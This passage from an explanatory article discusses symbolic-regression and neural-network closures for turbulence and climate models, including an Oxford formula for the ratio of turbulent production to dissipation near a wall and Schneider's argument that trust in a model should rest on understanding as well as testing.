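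Other groups have given language models a smaller role. Liu and colleagues describe how Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to propose wall models for rough, rotating and other difficult flows. People then coded, trained and tested the proposals, which improved on the baseline models.

### A formula for flow near a wall

Jianou Jiang and Budimir Rosic automated less of the work. They combined an analysis of the physics with symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit data, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers use machine learning to simplify a longstanding turbulence problem*. *Physics of Fluids* published their study on 9 September 2026.

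Their formula concerns the energy budget of turbulence near a smooth wall. Turbulent motion gains energy from the average flow (production) and loses it to heat (dissipation). Close to the wall, the ratio of production to dissipation starts below one, rises to about 1.8 and then falls back towards one. A common simplification treats the two as equal, which overestimates dissipation by 80% at the peak.

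The assumption that production equals dissipation can make engineering predictions inaccurate. *A symbolic regression based modification to the Bradshaw's assumption* describes how models that rely on it underestimate turbulence when pressure rises along a surface and production exceeds dissipation. These models then predict that the flow separates from the surface earlier than it does.

The Oxford formula gives the ratio as a function of distance from the wall and has four constants. Jiang and Rosic fitted the constants to simulations of channel flow, then compared the formula with 19 profiles from four other simulation codes without refitting it. It closely matched the flow near the wall in channels, pipes and boundary layers. In a separate test on simulation data, it reduced the error in estimated dissipation by 88% to 95% compared with assuming equality.

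The 19 profiles are a good test of whether the formula describes flows near smooth walls, but they are not 19 independent checks, because the three kinds of flow behave much alike there. The error reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers have known since at least 1988 that production and dissipation differ near a wall. Jiang and Rosic's evidence is offline, and they have not yet shown that the formula improves a full flow simulation. NGM2 also succeeded offline but blew up in simulations.

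### Schneider's argument for understanding

Tapio Schneider's essay of September 2026 asks when scientists need to understand a model in order to trust it. Schneider wrote it in response to the proof that a specially chosen outside force can make the Navier–Stokes equations blow up. (In November, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that mathematicians using AI had also found singularities without an outside force.)

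Schneider distinguishes the scientific aim of explaining how things work from that of predicting or building them. The second can succeed without the first when people can check the predictions. Forecasters can trust a weather model that explains nothing because they compare its output with the weather every day. Biologists can likewise check the protein shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold against measured ones.

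Climate projections and aircraft designs are harder to check in time. Engineers are building storm drains now for rainfall that will test them only decades later. Schneider argues that trust in such predictions has to come from an auditable chain of cause and effect from the assumptions to the result, in which each link has known limits and can be tested separately. The essay also explains how Schneider's climate-modelling group, CliMA, uses AI, so it is partly a defence of that group's approach.

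O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, say that existing climate models earned trust partly because scientists can sometimes trace a success or failure to a particular component. The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, argues that trust in AI models also depends on understanding their components, not just how their inputs relate to their outputs.

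A short formula does not always provide that understanding. *Data-driven Symbolic Closure for Turbulence Modeling in the Lattice Boltzmann Framework* (2026) presents a readable closure that worked in a channel flow outside its training data, but nobody has derived its fitted coefficients and fractional exponents from theory. AI agents are also better at finding laws than at explaining them. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on research at Tsinghua University, says that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the law behind the data in 35% of test problems and the underlying mechanism in about 14%. NGM4 is easier to understand than most discovered formulas because people could derive it afterwards.

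### The case for relying on tests

Turbulence modelling provides the best argument against requiring an interpretable formula. Modellers use Smagorinsky's closure because it gives reasonable simulations, even though it predicts the stress inaccurately. NGM2 is just as easy to read but became unstable in simulations, while the Rice group's network ran stably although nobody could interpret it. Even NGM4's limit on grid resolution came from simulations.

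Engineers also rely on flow simulations without a complete mathematical theory of the equations. In a post written before the September proof, Tao (2026) called computational fluid dynamics a mature subject whose practical abilities and limits are well understood. Tao wrote that a theorem about blow-up would not radically change how people model weather or climate.

Schneider's standard does not strictly require a formula either. A neural network can be one link in an auditable chain if researchers test it separately and establish its limits. They can also examine what it does. In the Cornell damping problem, a network with 26,000 weights calculated the damping from the flow's spectrum. Liu and colleagues found that its output barely changed with the input, so in practice the network was a fixed damping law.

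Scientists already use networks that replace much more of a model than a closure does, because those networks have done well in tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Climate Scientists Use Artificial Intelligence?* describes ACE, a network that imitates a climate model and runs about 100 times faster. Schmidt says researchers can judge how far to trust such emulators by comparing them with the original physics-based models. Some weather emulators now beat the physics-based models on certain short-term forecasts.

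This approach is weak because tests cover only the conditions researchers think to try. Schmidt reports that the atmospheric emulators compared in one project made good short-term forecasts but gave widely different and mostly unreliable answers when the researchers warmed the whole ocean. Weather emulators learn, for example, that tomorrow usually resembles today, and they apply this even after a sudden change. Networks inside physics-based models become numerically unstable or give nonsense more often than standard closures, and Schmidt considers most models that use them still experimental.

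*Data-enabled discovery of specific and generalisable turbulence closures* attributes similar failures in turbulence models to training that mixes general physics with quirks of the training data. It uses readable formulas to separate the two, because separating them in a neural network's weights would be much harder.

Tests can therefore be enough for a closure that modellers use only in conditions like those they have tested. Schneider has the stronger case for climate closures, which also have to work in a warmer ocean and atmosphere that nobody has observed. A derivation doesn't guarantee that a closure will work there, but it can show in advance where the closure may fail. For instance, NGM4's Taylor series stops being a useful approximation once the filter is wider than the eddies.
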